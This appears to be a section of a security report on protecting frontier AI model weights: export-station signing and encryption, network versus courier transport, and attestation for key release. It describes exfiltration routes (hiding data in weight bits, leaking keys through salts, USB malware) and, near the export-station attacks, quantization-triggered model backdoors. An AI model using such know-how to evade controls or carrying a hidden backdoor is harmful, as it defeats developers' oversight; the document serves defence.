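A developer that serves the public from its training site has to divide the site's chips and power between serving users and developing its next model. Even the largest companies are short of capacity for both customers and developers. Google designs its own AI chips, yet Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, told investors in July that the company was still "supply constrained". The Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* reports that three months later Google's new model, Gemini 4 Argon, was used far more than Gemini 3 despite limited capacity. Reinforcement learning also competes for the site's capacity if the machines that generate the model's outputs are there.

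Suppose a chip generates 500 tokens per second on average and draws 2 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. Generating a trillion tokens a day would then require roughly 23,000 chips and 46 megawatts, which a large campus could accommodate. But if demand quadrupled every year, as traffic through Google's APIs did, the service would need 185 megawatts after one year and about 740 after two. The speed and power figures are assumptions, and a very large model might generate tokens several times more slowly, but at that rate of growth a popular model would quickly outgrow one campus under almost any assumptions.

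Space in a Weight Enclave is also more expensive than ordinary data center space. The SL5 draft requires racks shielded against electromagnetic leaks and two people with the highest level of vetting present at all times. Everyone without that vetting, including vendors' technicians, needs a constant escort. Guo and Tomlinson note that hardware in the largest AI data centers fails daily and sometimes hourly, so each serving rack adds repairs and visitors to the protected zone. A secure serving site elsewhere would have the same costs, but its visitors would not be in the building where the next model is being trained.

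Some training runs are already too large for a single site. Guo and Tomlinson say that training across several data centers avoids the power and cooling limits of any one site, and they describe how Microsoft links its sites with dedicated optical fiber. Pichai advertises a Google network that joins a million chips at several sites into one machine. A developer that trains this way has no single training site to serve from. It also sends data about the model between sites throughout training, which the SL5 draft would largely prevent, so its training sites are less isolated long before the first release.

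### Distance and outages

Distance to users is a fairly small problem. Light in optical fiber covers about 200,000 kilometers per second, so a user 10,000 kilometers away waits at least a tenth of a second for a signal to go out and back. Real cable routes are longer, but someone reading a written answer will hardly notice the delay. It matters more in spoken conversation and for software agents that call the model many times in a row. An agent on the user's computer that makes 200 requests, each dependent on the last, would lose at least 20 seconds.

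Outages are more serious, because a failure at the only site stops the service for everyone. If the site works 99.9 percent of the time, users lose the service for almost nine hours a year. With two such sites that fail independently and can each handle all the traffic, the expected loss is about half a minute a year. Attackers can also cause outages. Guo and Tomlinson describe requests designed to consume so much computation that they slow the service or shut it down, as well as attacks on a data center's power and cooling. If the model is served from the training site, a successful attack on power or cooling also stops training.

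To keep serving users during an outage at the training site, a developer needs a second site with its own copy of the weights. Even if the developer built that site specifically for secure inference, someone would have to deliver every new version there. A company that promises uninterrupted service therefore can't avoid the transfer, although it can send the weights to one site instead of ten.

### Planning capacity together, or keeping only the most sensitive models on site

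Some of the shortage comes from planning training and serving separately. A developer that plans them together can choose a site with enough power for both. It can serve users on chips that would otherwise be idle between training runs, and use serving chips to generate reinforcement learning attempts at night, when demand is lower. In the earlier example, this would eliminate all 1,000 remote reinforcement learning updates. However, Guo and Tomlinson warn that if software fails to clear an accelerator's memory properly, the next user may be able to read what remains. A chip that moves from the training enclave to the serving enclave could bring parts of an unreleased model with it.

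Joint planning makes better use of a site, but serving a mass-market model from that site would still produce as much outgoing traffic and leave the service without a backup.

A developer can avoid them by keeping only its most dangerous models on site and exporting the others. Much of the demand may be for the exported models. Pichai says Google's smaller Flash models attract heavy demand because they combine good performance with low cost. Developers sometimes release their strongest models to a small group first. According to The Free Press Journal, Google will offer Gemini 4 Carbon, which Pichai calls its strongest frontier model, to selected cybersecurity experts before releasing it more widely. A group like that could be small enough to serve through a capped link. If 10,000 experts each received 100,000 tokens a day, they would use a billion tokens a day, and the theft would take 250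 days. With 1,000 experts, it would take almost seven years.

Serving users from the training site works only while the group of users stays small. Once the developer wants to sell the model to everyone, it has to raise the cap, turn customers away or export the weights. Keeping the model on site first still delays the export, and with each month of delay, a thief would get a somewhat older model. But if the model is still valuable when it is widely released, the developer needs a safe way to move it.

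## How is a checkpoint approved, signed and encrypted before it leaves?

A developer should send every release of its weights through an export station, because nobody can watch every machine in a training cluster closely enough. The station is a few dedicated machines inside the training enclave that control the only way out for large files. The SL5 draft doesn't describe how staff should prepare or approve these files. RAND's published list of controls for weights includes encryption, hashes and signatures, but no export step.

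The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for data transfers* (2026) require a "trustworthy source" to review, authorize and digitally sign data before it is exported from a SECRET or TOP SECRET system. Only people and systems that the chief information security officer has approved can act as trustworthy sources. One way to apply these rules to a model is an eight-step procedure.

| Step | What happens | Who can stop it |
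|---|---|---|
| Freeze | The training system makes one checkpoint read-only and signs a record of it | Head of training |
| Convert | Two machines separately turn the checkpoint into inference files | Safety team, if the converted model fails its tests |
| Hash | A program fingerprints every file and lists the results in a manifest | Station operator, if the two conversions differ |
| Sign | A hardware security module signs the manifest | Release manager |
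| Authorize | Two people approve the manifest, destination and date | Either approver |
| Encrypt | The station encrypts the files with a new key | The security module, if an approval is missing |
| Log | The station records the export in storage that nobody can edit | Security team, if the record is incomplete |
| Release | A guard checks the package and lets it out | Duty officer, or the guard if a check fails |

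Freezing the checkpoint comes first because training keeps writing new ones, and an approval is worthless if the file changes before release. The station then converts the checkpoint on two machines and compares the outputs. It does this because the conversion software reads and rewrites every weight, which gives malicious code a good opportunity to alter the model. An attacker who controls only one of the machines can't alter the model without making the outputs differ. The comparison works only if the software always produces the same output from the same input, so engineers have to remove any random choices from it.

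The log should stay inside the enclave because an encryption key is short enough to hide in just one of the few lines needed for each export.

### What a signed manifest proves

A hash is a short number that a program computes from a file's contents. The common SHA-256 method produces a 256-bit hash, and changing a single weight in a terabyte of weights gives a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash, so an approver can identify a 2 TB package by one line of text.

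*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signature format that suits this step. OpenSSF is an industry foundation for open-source software security. The format lists the hash of every file in a package and covers the whole list with one digital signature. The list and signature are stored in a separate file, so a serving site can check the package without changing it. The format works with a company's own certificates, so an enclave without internet access can use it. It also works with a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and uses them without revealing them. With an HSM, the station never holds the private signing key.

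A valid signature proves that someone with access to the developer's signing key signed this list, and that no file on it has changed since. It doesn't prove that the files came from the right checkpoint, that the model is safe, or that two people agreed to release it. Signing also doesn't hide the files' contents, so anyone who obtains a signed but unencrypted package can run the model. In June 2025, Maruseac and colleagues still listed the model version and training data sources as information to add later. An old release's signature stays valid, so a serving site that checks only the signature might accept last year's model with a flaw the developer has since fixed.

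Approvers also need evidence that connects the package to the frozen checkpoint. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a signed conversion record. The record contains hashes of the original weights, the converted file and the conversion program, and it states how much rounding changed the weights in each layer. The proposal is one person's draft for the body that sets internet standards, and it expires on October 2, 2026. A developer could keep such a record without waiting for a standard.

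### Two approvers, at least one of them a custodian

Dual authorization requires two authorized people to approve an action. The Australian rule would accept a single trustworthy source, which could be a machine. For weights, Thiergart and colleagues require at least one of the two approvers to be a custodian at SenL-5, the highest of five personnel levels in the SL5 draft.

A custodian fills in a disclosure form modeled on the one for US government security clearances. The company interviews the custodian and their references, repeats the screening every 13 months, monitors the custodian's use of the most sensitive systems, and restricts which jobs they may take after leaving. Thiergart and colleagues still consider private vetting inherently limited, and say a company may need the government's help to vet people well enough for this attacker.

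They also want technology to enforce the two-person rule, so that a manager in a hurry can't waive it. The HSM at the export station can do this by issuing an encryption key only after it has both approvers' signatures on the same manifest, destination and date. Each approver should read and sign the request on a separate device, because a compromised station could show both of them one hash and submit another.

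The US government rule that the SL5 draft adopts suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder. Rotation stops two dishonest colleagues from always working together, but it can also pair them by chance. Suppose a foreign intelligence service has recruited two of a developer's ten custodians, and the developer draws two at random for each export. The chance of drawing both is 2/10 × 1/9, or about 2.2 percent. With 12 exports a year, as in the earlier example, the chance of drawing both at least once in a year is about 24 percent. If every export needed three approvers, these two could never release a package by themselves. Adding a third approver seems worth that person's time on 12 days a year, although an attacker may recruit a third custodian over several years.

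### Encrypting the files, then encrypting the key

After both approvals, the HSM generates a data key, a random 256-bit number used only for this package, and the station encrypts the files with it. The station then encrypts the data key with a second key and sends the encrypted data key with the package. This method is called envelope encryption.

For a transfer, the second key is a pair. The export station has the public half, which can only lock the data key. The private half, which unlocks it, stays in an HSM at the receiving site. An HSM is usually far too slow to decrypt terabytes of weights, but with envelope encryption it only has to unlock the 32-byte data key. The developer can control access to the package by deciding when the receiving HSM may unlock that key.

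### Why the file has to be cut up

The most common choice for encrypting the files is AES-GCM, a form of authenticated encryption. It makes the data unreadable and adds a tag, usually 16 bytes long, for detecting changes.

AES-GCM can encrypt at most 2³⁹ − 256 bits in one message, which is just under 64 GiB, or 68.7 GB. It combines each 16-byte block of data with a secret mask generated from a 32-bit block counter. If the counter ran out and started again, two blocks would have the same mask, and an eavesdropper could cancel it out by comparing the encrypted blocks. Smith (2017), in *RFC Errata*, converts the limit to 2³⁶ − 32 bytes and points out that an internet standard had allowed one byte too many. A 1 TB package must therefore be split into at least 15 chunks (1,000 ÷ 68.7 = 14.6), each encrypted as a separate message. The 2 TB package in the earlier example needs 30 chunks, and Kimi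 K3 at 16 bits needs 82.

Splitting the file into chunks gives an attacker new ways to tamper with it. Each chunk has its own valid tag, so if the attacker swaps the fourth and the ninth, both still decrypt without an error and the serving site gets a scrambled model. The attacker could also drop the last chunk or insert one from an older release that used the same key.

Google's *Streaming Authenticated Encryption with Associated Data (Streaming AEAD)* explains how its Tink encryption library prevents this. Tink usually cuts a file into segments of about 1 MB, so the receiver can check and decrypt them one at a time. AES-GCM needs a nonce, a 12-byte number that must be different for every message under the same key. Tink builds it from 7 random bytes that stay the same throughout the file, 4 bytes for the segment's position, and 1 byte that marks the last segment. If someone moves a segment,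 the receiver computes a different nonce and the tag no longer matches. Tink also derives a new key for every file from a random number called a salt, so a segment from another file fails the check too. A 1 TB file has about 954,000 segments, and their tags add only 15 MB.

Google warns programmers that an attacker can still cut a file short if their software mistakes a decryption error for the normal end of the file.

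The signed manifest should also list the position, size and hash of every chunk. The tags prove only that whoever encrypted the chunks had the data key, so a thief with that key could encrypt different chunks and produce valid tags. The thief couldn't sign a manifest listing those chunks without the signing key.

Using a new data key for each package avoids two other problems with AES-GCM. NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2025) notes that a repeated nonce can expose the secret used to compute authentication tags, which would let an attacker forge them. It also gives a limit of 2³² messages per key when software picks nonces at random, about 4,500 times the number of segments in 1 TB. The total amount of data isn't a concern because 1 TB is about 2⁴⁰ bytes and, according to Amazon Web Services, NIST's specification suggests a ceiling of 2⁶⁸ bytes per key.

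Chunking may eventually become simpler, because NIST is working on another type of encryption that would probably allow larger messages. NIST's *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) also proposes a wider version of GCM with 256-bit blocks, but in June 2026 the agency was still collecting comments and had no draft text.

### A separate key for each destination

A developer with ten serving sites could encrypt the package once with a data key, then encrypt that key separately with each site's public key. The encrypted keys add only a few kilobytes. If the developer stops trusting a site, the next release won't include an encrypted key for it.

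All ten copies would still open with the same data key. An attacker who stole the key at any of the ten sites could open a package intercepted on the way to any of them, so 100 combinations of stolen key and stolen package would work. With a different data key for each site, the key and package must be for the same site, so only ten combinations work. The station would have to encrypt the files ten times and send out 20 TB per release instead of 2 TB. At an assumed 2 GB per second, each encryption takes about 17 minutes and all ten take less than three hours, which is manageable with only 12 releases a year.

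The station can also tie each package to its destination. AES-GCM and Tink accept associated data, which the sender doesn't encrypt but the receiver must match exactly to decrypt the package. Google's example is a medical database that uses the patient's ID as associated data, so nobody can move one patient's history to another's record. For a release package, the associated data could be the site's name and the model version.

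A state attacker who can't read a package today can record it and try to decrypt it later with a large quantum computer. The AES encryption should remain secure, because the best known quantum attack on a 256-bit key would still take about 2¹²⁸ steps. The locked data key is the weak part, because a large quantum computer could calculate the private half of an RSA or elliptic-curve key pair from the public half. The attacker could then unlock the data key and decrypt the recording. The developer couldn't prevent this by then, since the attacker would already have everything needed.

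The station should lock the data key with both a post-quantum method such as ML-KEM, which NIST standardized in 2024, and an older method, so that an attacker has to break both. The strongest version of ML-KEM adds only about 1.6 kilobytes to a 2 TB package, so it is worth including even though nobody knows when a quantum computer large enough to break the older method will exist, and a ten-year-old model may not be worth much by then.

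Making signatures quantum-resistant is less urgent. An attacker who learns to forge a signature in ten years can't use it to change a package that a serving site checked and loaded today, so the developer only has to replace the signature method before quantum computers can break it. Sharif notes that the method in his draft is not quantum-resistant and plans to add one that is.

### What a guard can and cannot inspect

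Organizations that move data between networks of different sensitivity often use a cross-domain guard, a device that inspects content before letting it pass. Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* reports that defense and intelligence agencies have long relied on this kind of technology. NCSC's *Cross domain approach and architecture*, the British government's guidance, describes cross domain as a way to understand and reduce the risks in each data flow, and warns that it is "not just a single appliance" between two networks. That advice matters a lot for weights, because they contain almost nothing the usual appliance can inspect.

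The usual checks look for readable content. In June, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised staff who export files manually to look for unsuitable classification markings. For SECRET and TOP SECRET systems, its examples of further checks include validating digital signatures and searching all text for keywords. Staff should quarantine any file that fails a check until someone reviews it.

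A guard can run a keyword search for a secret project name in a report, but an encrypted package looks like random numbers. Decrypting the package wouldn't help much, because weights are long lists of values such as 0.0173 and −0.0042. The guard could read the configuration file, but that is a tiny part of the package.

Weights also have room for hidden data. An insider who overwrote the lowest bit of every weight in a 16-bit model with 1 trillion parameters could hide 125 GB, enough for the training code and a large archive of internal documents. Each weight would change by less than 1 percent, so the model would probably still work well enough that no user would notice. Comparing two separate conversions would reveal bits that someone changed during conversion, but not bits that someone had already changed in the checkpoint.

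The guard can still check whether the package is exactly the one that people approved if it has a permit listing the hashes of the encrypted chunks. Only a machine with the data key can check whether those chunks contain the approved files, so the developer should use a checking machine from a different supplier than the station's. The checking machine decrypts the package, compares it with the signed manifest and issues the permit. The permit stays in the guard, so the checking machine can't use it to send the key outside.

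| What the guard checks | What this stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of each encrypted chunk | Changing or swapping files after approval | Files that the approvers approved by mistake |
| Exact size | Adding data after the last chunk | Data hidden inside the approved files |
| Both approvers' signatures | A release that one person arranges alone | Two dishonest approvers |
| Destination | Sending the package to an unapproved site | Theft at the approved site |
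| One-time permit number | Sending an approved package twice | Theft of the first copy |

The guard has to check each chunk before sending it. If it computed one hash for the whole package while the data flowed through, it would detect a mismatch only after 2 TB had left.

Thiergart and colleagues cite NIST's comment that the most trustworthy guards are generally not available as ordinary commercial products. A guard for weights can be much simpler than those products because it doesn't have to interpret documents or images. It compares numbers and needs no decryption keys, so its program can be short enough for experts to verify line by line.

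### Attacks on the export station

An insider has the best chance of substituting a package before it is approved. If an engineer replaces the files after approval, the hashes no longer match and the guard stops the release. But if the engineer marks the unfinished next model as the checkpoint to release, every later step can follow the rules and still send out the wrong model, because approvers can't tell which model a 64-character hash belongs to by looking at it. The approvers should look up the hash in the training system's signed records themselves rather than accept the name on the request. The safety team can also compare the converted model's test results with those of the model it expected.

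The insider could also leave the weights alone and replace the destination's public key with a thief's. The station would then encrypt the data key so that the thief could decrypt it, even though the package still named the right destination. To prevent this, the HSM should use a fixed list of the serving sites' public keys, and changing that list should require the same approvals as exporting a model.

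A compromised export station is more dangerous because it has both the weights and the data key. If the attacker can record the package outside, the station only has to leak the 32-byte key, which it can hide in the package before anyone computes the hashes. It could hide the key in the unencrypted salt of 32 random bytes that starts each file in Tink's format with 256-bit keys. Malicious software could scramble the data key with a secret that the attacker knows and use the result as the salt. The salt would look random, and the package would decrypt normally and pass every check in the table.

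A second layer of encryption makes this route much harder to exploit. After the guard approves the package, another machine from a different supplier can encrypt all of it, including the suspicious salt, with its own key. This second machine receives only encrypted weights, and the first machine has no access to the second key. The SL5 draft applies the same principle to network links between facilities, requiring two encryption devices in series from different suppliers. Someone who recorded the package would have to compromise both machines, which an SL5 attacker may still manage by infiltrating both suppliers.

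The station could also signal the key to the outside through the timing of its transmissions, its power use or its radio emissions. Sending data at a constant rate helps against timing signals, and the shielding and power conditioning that the SL5 draft requires help against the other two. The station should have no permanent storage, and staff should cut its power after each release so it doesn't keep the key.

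These steps don't protect against a model that was tampered with before the developer signed it, and the signature makes such a model look more trustworthy than it is. Sharif cites research in which malicious changes to models with reduced precision succeeded 88.7 percent of the time and passed all standard security checks. In these attacks, the original model appears harmless, and the bad behavior shows up only after conversion to fewer bits. Sharif proposes rejecting any converted model with unusually large rounding errors. That would catch crude changes, but an attacker who keeps the errors within the normal range could evade it.

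The safety team should test the exact files that will leave, after conversion and before signing, because tests of the original checkpoint can't find a fault that appears only in the converted version. Even good tests can miss a backdoor that responds only to a secret phrase. If someone discovers one later, the developer can use the export log to find every site that received the affected files and tell each to stop using the model.

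## Should the encrypted checkpoint travel over a network or on physical media?

Once the guard has passed the encrypted package, the developer can send it to the serving sites over optical fiber or have couriers carry it on a drive. The SL5 draft permits encrypted links between facilities of the outer SL5 Network, including remote offices. But Thiergart and colleagues forbid direct network links between Weight Enclaves, so a full set of weights has to travel between enclaves on a drive. An enclave can exchange small files with the outer network through its capped boundary, so a manifest or a locked key could presumably reach another enclave that way.

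A developer that sends weights over a network therefore departs from the draft. Network transfer is still worth examining because it delivers a model within hours and because Thiergart and colleagues say new evidence may change their requirements.

### Two encryptors in series

A network encryptor is a box at the edge of a facility that encrypts all traffic passing through it. The draft requires two in series, from different suppliers. This follows the "Rule of Two" from the US National Security Agency (NSA) program for protecting classified data with commercial products.

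At the sending facility, the first box encrypts each packet and the second box encrypts the result. A matching pair at the receiving end removes the two layers in reverse order. Someone who taps the fiber can see when data flows and how much, but would have to break both layers to reach the encrypted package.

The second box protects the link if an attacker knows a secret flaw in the first. Suppose a state can break into one encryptor product in five. If the flaws are independent, it can break into both boxes on a link in only one case in 25. Thiergart and colleagues count two suppliers as different if different companies make the boxes, but two companies can still buy the same chip or use the same software library, so a developer should check for shared parts. It should also have separate teams manage the two boxes, so that one stolen administrator account can't open both.

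Each box must meet at least Level 3 of the four levels in FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for encryption devices. At Level 3, a device must erase its keys when it detects that someone has opened its case. The NSA certifies stronger equipment, known as Type 1, for classified information, but only the government and its contractors can get it. Thiergart and colleagues say Type 1 may be preferable if the government cooperates, and leave open whether Level 3 is good enough against the attacker they assume.

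The cable needs protection too. The SL5 draft requires a protected distribution system, meaning hardened conduit or cable with alarms, for all Weight Enclave traffic that leaves the hardened area, even if it is encrypted. Ordinary rules for secure government facilities require one only for unencrypted traffic. The SL5 requirement is practical between two buildings on a campus, but over hundreds of kilometers the developer normally has to rent fiber from a telephone company, and an attacker can tap it anywhere along the route.

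Thiergart and colleagues doubt that anyone can secure such a long link against a state, probably because of the equipment more than the mathematics of encryption. Encryptors process stolen weights the same way as an authorized release. If malicious code in the enclave sends the weights into the link, the encryptors will encrypt them, which also hides them from anyone monitoring the line.

A data diode between the export station and the first encryptor lets data out but not in, so someone who captures the serving site can't attack the station through the link. The diode goes before the encryptor because encryptors have to exchange messages in both directions to agree on keys. The serving site can't send a request back through the diode for lost packets, so the station should include some redundant data that the site can use to reconstruct small losses.

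### Connecting the link only during a transfer

The developer can disconnect the fiber between releases. The SL5 draft builds on US government controls that suggest disconnecting external network interfaces except when someone explicitly needs them. However, the draft bans direct links between Weight Enclaves, with no exception for temporary ones, so even a fiber connected only during releases would require a change to the rule.

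The switch should be a plug that two people insert by hand after checking the export approval, because an attacker who has taken over the management network could operate a software switch. Once the cable is connected, the encryptors establish new keys and the station sends the package. The same two people then unplug the cable and log the time. Sending 1 TB to each of ten sites over a link that carries 10 gigabits per second takes about 2.2 hours. With twelve releases a year, the link would be connected for about 27 hours, compared with 8,760 hours for a permanent link.

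This removes most of an attacker's opportunities to probe the link or control malicious code through it, but it does less against code that can wait. Rodriguez and Harris's *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (2024) is an interview with the director of the RAND center whose team wrote the 2024 report on weights. Nevo describes how attackers, believed to be Russian intelligence, put a backdoor into updates from the software company SolarWinds. Their malware stayed silent for about two weeks before contacting its controllers, and the attackers then had roughly 14 months of undetected access. Code written to wait for the next release could send out 1 TB over a 10-gigabit connection in only 13 minutes.

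The guard should block that, and as a backup, a hardware counter can cut the link after the expected amount of data. The counter has to be strict, because if it allows 1 percent more than the planned 10 TB, malicious code that gets past the guard can send 100 GB with each release, which is a tenth of the model.

### How couriers would carry it

The SL5 draft doesn't specify the details of physical transport, but governments have long experience moving secrets by hand. A private developer can copy their rules even if its weights aren't classified.

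US rules for contractors require a courier to have the right clearance and a briefing, carry photo identification, and keep the material in their personal possession at all times. If the trip includes an overnight stop, the contractor must arrange storage at an approved facility before the courier leaves. The sender wraps secret documents in two opaque layers, and the recipient returns a signed receipt. The Australian Signals Directorate calls for write-once media when staff carry data between systems in different security domains, unless the receiving system can guarantee read-only access.

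Adapted to weights, the procedure could have eight steps.

1. Staff buy new drives from several sellers without revealing the purpose and choose among them at random. They inspect the drives before use. For critical hardware, Thiergart and colleagues suggest X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests.
2. A machine in the training enclave writes the approved encrypted chunks to one drive per site. A second machine reads each drive back and compares the hashes with the manifest.
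3. Two custodians seal each drive in a tamper-evident bag, lock the bag in a case, and photograph the numbered seal. They send the photograph to the receiving site over the capped link.
4. Two couriers take the case directly to the site. They stay together, and neither has access to the decryption key.
5. Two custodians at the site compare the seal with the photograph, X-ray the drive again, and sign for it.
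6. A reader machine with no other connections copies the encrypted chunks and checks their hashes against the signed manifest.
7. The training site sends the locked data key over the capped link.
8. Two people destroy the drive and record its serial number.

In envelope encryption, the encrypted data key normally travels with the data, so someone who steals both can wait for a chance to break into the receiving site's hardware security module and decrypt the key. If the developer instead holds the key back until the drive has arrived intact, it can delete the key if the drive is stolen. The drive then stays unreadable even if the attacker later captures the receiving site.

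Withholding the decryption key until the checkpoint arrives is much less useful over a network, because a wiretap leaves no visible evidence like the broken seal on a tampered package. The developer would see a normal delivery and send the key, which the attacker could also record.

Seals are only moderately reliable against a state, whose specialists may be able to open and reseal a bag. Copying 1 TB from a fast drive takes about 17 minutes, so the couriers can't leave the case unattended even briefly, such as in a hotel safe during dinner.

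It's safer for the receiving site to keep its backup of the encrypted package on its own protected storage and destroy the drive. A drive in a cupboard is easy to steal, and its absence may go unnoticed for months. Erasing a solid-state drive instead can leave data in spare memory that the computer can't address. The NSA's standard is to grind such drives into particles of about 2 millimeters.

### Sending 1 TB to ten sites

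Suppose a developer encrypts a 1 TB package separately for each of ten sites. The network option uses one 10-gigabit connection out of the training site. For the courier option, one machine writes each drive at 1 GB per second and another reads it back at the same speed, which takes about 33 minutes per drive. The couriers to the farthest site leave first and travel for 24 hours, and inspection and copying on arrival take another two hours. The comparison excludes approval time, which is the same for every route.

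| | Permanent link | Temporary link | Couriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until all ten sites have the package | 2.2 hours | 2.2 hours, plus connecting the cable | About 27 hours |
| Staff | Technicians who maintain the encryptors all year | The same technicians, plus two people at each end during a release | 20 couriers, each away for about two days |
| Delay to an urgent fix that needs new weights | Hours | Hours, plus gathering the staff | Just over a day |
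| What an interceptor gets | A recording under link and package encryption, probably unnoticed | The same | A drive under package encryption, probably missed at once |
| Channel open afterwards | Yes | No | No |

The network is about 12 times faster, but the couriers still deliver 10 TB in 27 hours, which equals a continuous connection of about 820 megabits per second. A larger package hardly delays them, because they spend most of that time traveling.

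Staffing is a bigger burden. Each release takes 20 couriers two days each, or 40 working days. Twelve releases take 480 working days, a little more than two full-time jobs, but the developer needs 20 vetted people who can leave on the same day. Four people could do the job in two pairs, each visiting five sites, but the last site would wait most of a week and each pair would set out with five drives.

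A network also needs equipment and maintenance. Ten sites need at least 22 encryptors, two at each site and a shared pair at the training site, or 40 if every link has its own pair at both ends. Each link works only if all four encryptors along it work. If each is available 99.9 percent of the time, the link is down for about 35 hours a year. Thiergart and colleagues want encryptors to block traffic when they fail, and they list backup arrangements as an open question. For a monthly release, an outage of a few hours is only a minor inconvenience.

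An extra day matters most if someone discovers a dangerous fault in a model that is already answering users. Without waiting for the couriers, the developer can send a short signed message over the capped link telling every site to switch the model off, or to return to the previous release if that release doesn't have the same fault. The developer may also be able to replace a small classifier instead of the main weights. At the illustrative cap of 100 kilobits per second, a file of up to about 1.2 GB arrives sooner over the link than by courier, but couriers would be faster for the 8 GB adapter in the earlier example.

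For a dozen releases a year, couriers look like the better choice. They delay a new model by at most a day and leave no fast link for an attacker to use. A developer whose service can't safely be switched off, for example because hospitals depend on it, has a stronger case for a temporary link.

### Drives can bring malicious code with them

Attackers have repeatedly used portable drives to breach isolated networks. According to Nevo, USB sticks are the most common way to move data, including finished models, in and out of such networks. Malware can infect an engineer's internet-connected computer, copy itself to a stick, and enter the isolated network when someone plugs the stick in. It then collects data and copies it to the next stick used to take files out.

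Nevo lists five programs that crossed in this way, including Agent.BTZ and Stuxnet. Stuxnet reached Iran's nuclear facilities and made centrifuges destroy themselves. It used at least four flaws that had not been publicly reported and could spread through shared network folders and printers. An SL5 attacker would have comparable tools.

The theft Nevo describes depends on memory sticks going back and forth. A release drive enters the training enclave new, makes one trip and is then destroyed in a grinder, so malicious code at the serving site can't use it to send anything back. The reader machine can also treat the drive as a plain sequence of numbered chunks, so it doesn't need to open folders, display file names or start programs. It can discard any data that isn't in the manifest.

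A solid-state drive still carries some risk because it contains a small processor with its own software, which an attacker could reprogram at the factory to attack the computer that reads the drive. Write-once magnetic tape is a good alternative, because a cartridge has no processor to reprogram and a modern one holds 18 TB or more. The tape machines stay inside the two facilities, where staff can inspect them. The cables need inspection too. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that anyone can buy a $180 USB cable with a hidden device that gives an attacker wireless control of the computer.

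A network connection wouldn't remove the risk of malicious code. The SolarWinds backdoor reached 18,000 organizations through ordinary software updates, and the attackers selected more than 200 of them for further attacks. Every serving site has to treat incoming packages as potentially malicious, however they arrive.

### Couriers become targets

Sending the checkpoint on physical media means relying on couriers, who can be bribed or threatened in a way that network encryption devices can't. An intelligence service can identify couriers by finding out who travels regularly between a developer's sites.

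In Nevo's example, a company gives 50 employees full access to its weights and is 98 percent sure that each one will not leak them. The chance that at least one will is almost two-thirds. The same calculation for 20 couriers gives 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 percent. But a courier, unlike those employees, has only an encrypted drive and cannot read the weights.

Sending couriers in pairs reduces the risk further. If each courier independently has a 2 percent chance of being dishonest, the chance that both members of at least one of ten pairs are dishonest is about 0.4 percent. Real cases may not be independent, since an intelligence service that has recruited one courier can ask for an introduction to another. The developer should therefore rotate the pairs and tell couriers their destination as late as possible.

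Two-person custody doesn't help much against armed robbers, but encryption and the withheld key still protect the weights. The developer can therefore tell its couriers to hand over the case rather than risk their lives. The robbery would only cause a delay while the site waits for another drive.

The network route also requires trusting people. Technicians install the encryptors, replace failed parts and manage the keys, and a dishonest technician may have months to work unobserved. A courier, by contrast, has the drive for a day and never needs to enter the room where staff decrypt it.

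### Documented deliveries

The best-documented delivery of a frontier model by hand took place in New Mexico in 2025. That January, Los Alamos National Laboratory announced that it would install OpenAI's models on its Venado supercomputer and move the machine to a classified network. OpenAI said in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* that it would work with Microsoft to deploy o1 or another model from the same series. Researchers from Lawrence Livermore and Sandia national laboratories would share the machine.

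Keating's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026), a Vox article quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, reports that an OpenAI representative arrived in May 2025 with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of the o3 model. On August 28, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that its Venado supercomputer was running o3 on a classified network.

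The case shows that a leading developer was willing to deliver weights by hand and that a weapons laboratory could use them. It is weaker evidence about security. The quoted passage mentions locks and guards but not encryption or who held a key. OpenAI had also been serving o3 to ChatGPT users since April, so copies were already in commercial data centers, where they might have been easier to steal. By Keating's account, Venado joined the secure network only in August, three months after the briefcases arrived, so isolation may not have been the reason for using briefcases. The laboratory says only that Venado moved to that network earlier that year.

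Companies have also moved ordinary data on physical media at a much larger scale. In 2016, Amazon Web Services introduced Snowmobile, a shipping container on a truck that carried up to 100 petabytes of encrypted data from customers' buildings to its data centers. The truck had satellite tracking and video surveillance, and customers could add a security escort. It could have held 100,000 packages of 1 TB, so a model's size does not prevent moving it by road.

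## How can the decryption key be released only to an approved serving machine?

A serving site cannot use an encrypted package until one of its machines gets the data key. In the designs so far, a hardware security module (HSM) at the site unlocks that key but cannot identify the machine requesting it. If the HSM relies on a password or certificate stored on the serving machine, a data center administrator can copy that credential to another computer, request the key and decrypt the model. NVIDIA considers the infrastructure owner the biggest theft risk for a company that deploys its model on someone else's machines.

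With remote attestation, the machine's chips sign a statement of what the machine is running, and this statement replaces the stored credential. The developer can then release the key only to approved software in a part of the machine that administrators can't read.

### The machine, the verifier and the key broker

That protected part is a trusted execution environment (TEE). The hardware encrypts its memory, keeps the host's operating system out, and turns off debugging tools that could pause a program and display its data. The host still supplies storage and network connections, but it handles only encrypted weights.

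Attestation involves the serving machine, a verifier and a key broker. When the serving machine starts a trusted execution environment, its processor hashes the software being loaded and signs the hash with the chip's private key. The verifier checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates and compares the hash with a list of approved values. The key broker releases the decryption key if the verifier's result satisfies the developer's policy.

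A draft submitted to the IETF, which sets internet standards, classifies key brokers as "relying parties", the general term for their role. The broker relies on the verifier's result, so an attacker who corrupts the verifier doesn't need to attack the broker.

One supplier may handle both attestation and key release. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* lists as validated a configuration in which Fortanix products do both. A state that had infiltrated that supplier could approve a false machine and send it the key. A developer aiming for SL5 should buy the two products from different companies, as the SL5 draft requires for network encryptors.

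### NVIDIA's procedure, step by step

In 2026, NVIDIA published a reference architecture for running proprietary models in customers' own data centers. Its TEE is a confidential virtual machine (CVM), a complete virtual computer whose memory the host can't read. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes the exchange, which can be summarized in eight steps.

1. The developer builds and signs the software image for the CVM. If an administrator adds a program that copies the weights, the image's hash changes and the machine fails the check in step 6.
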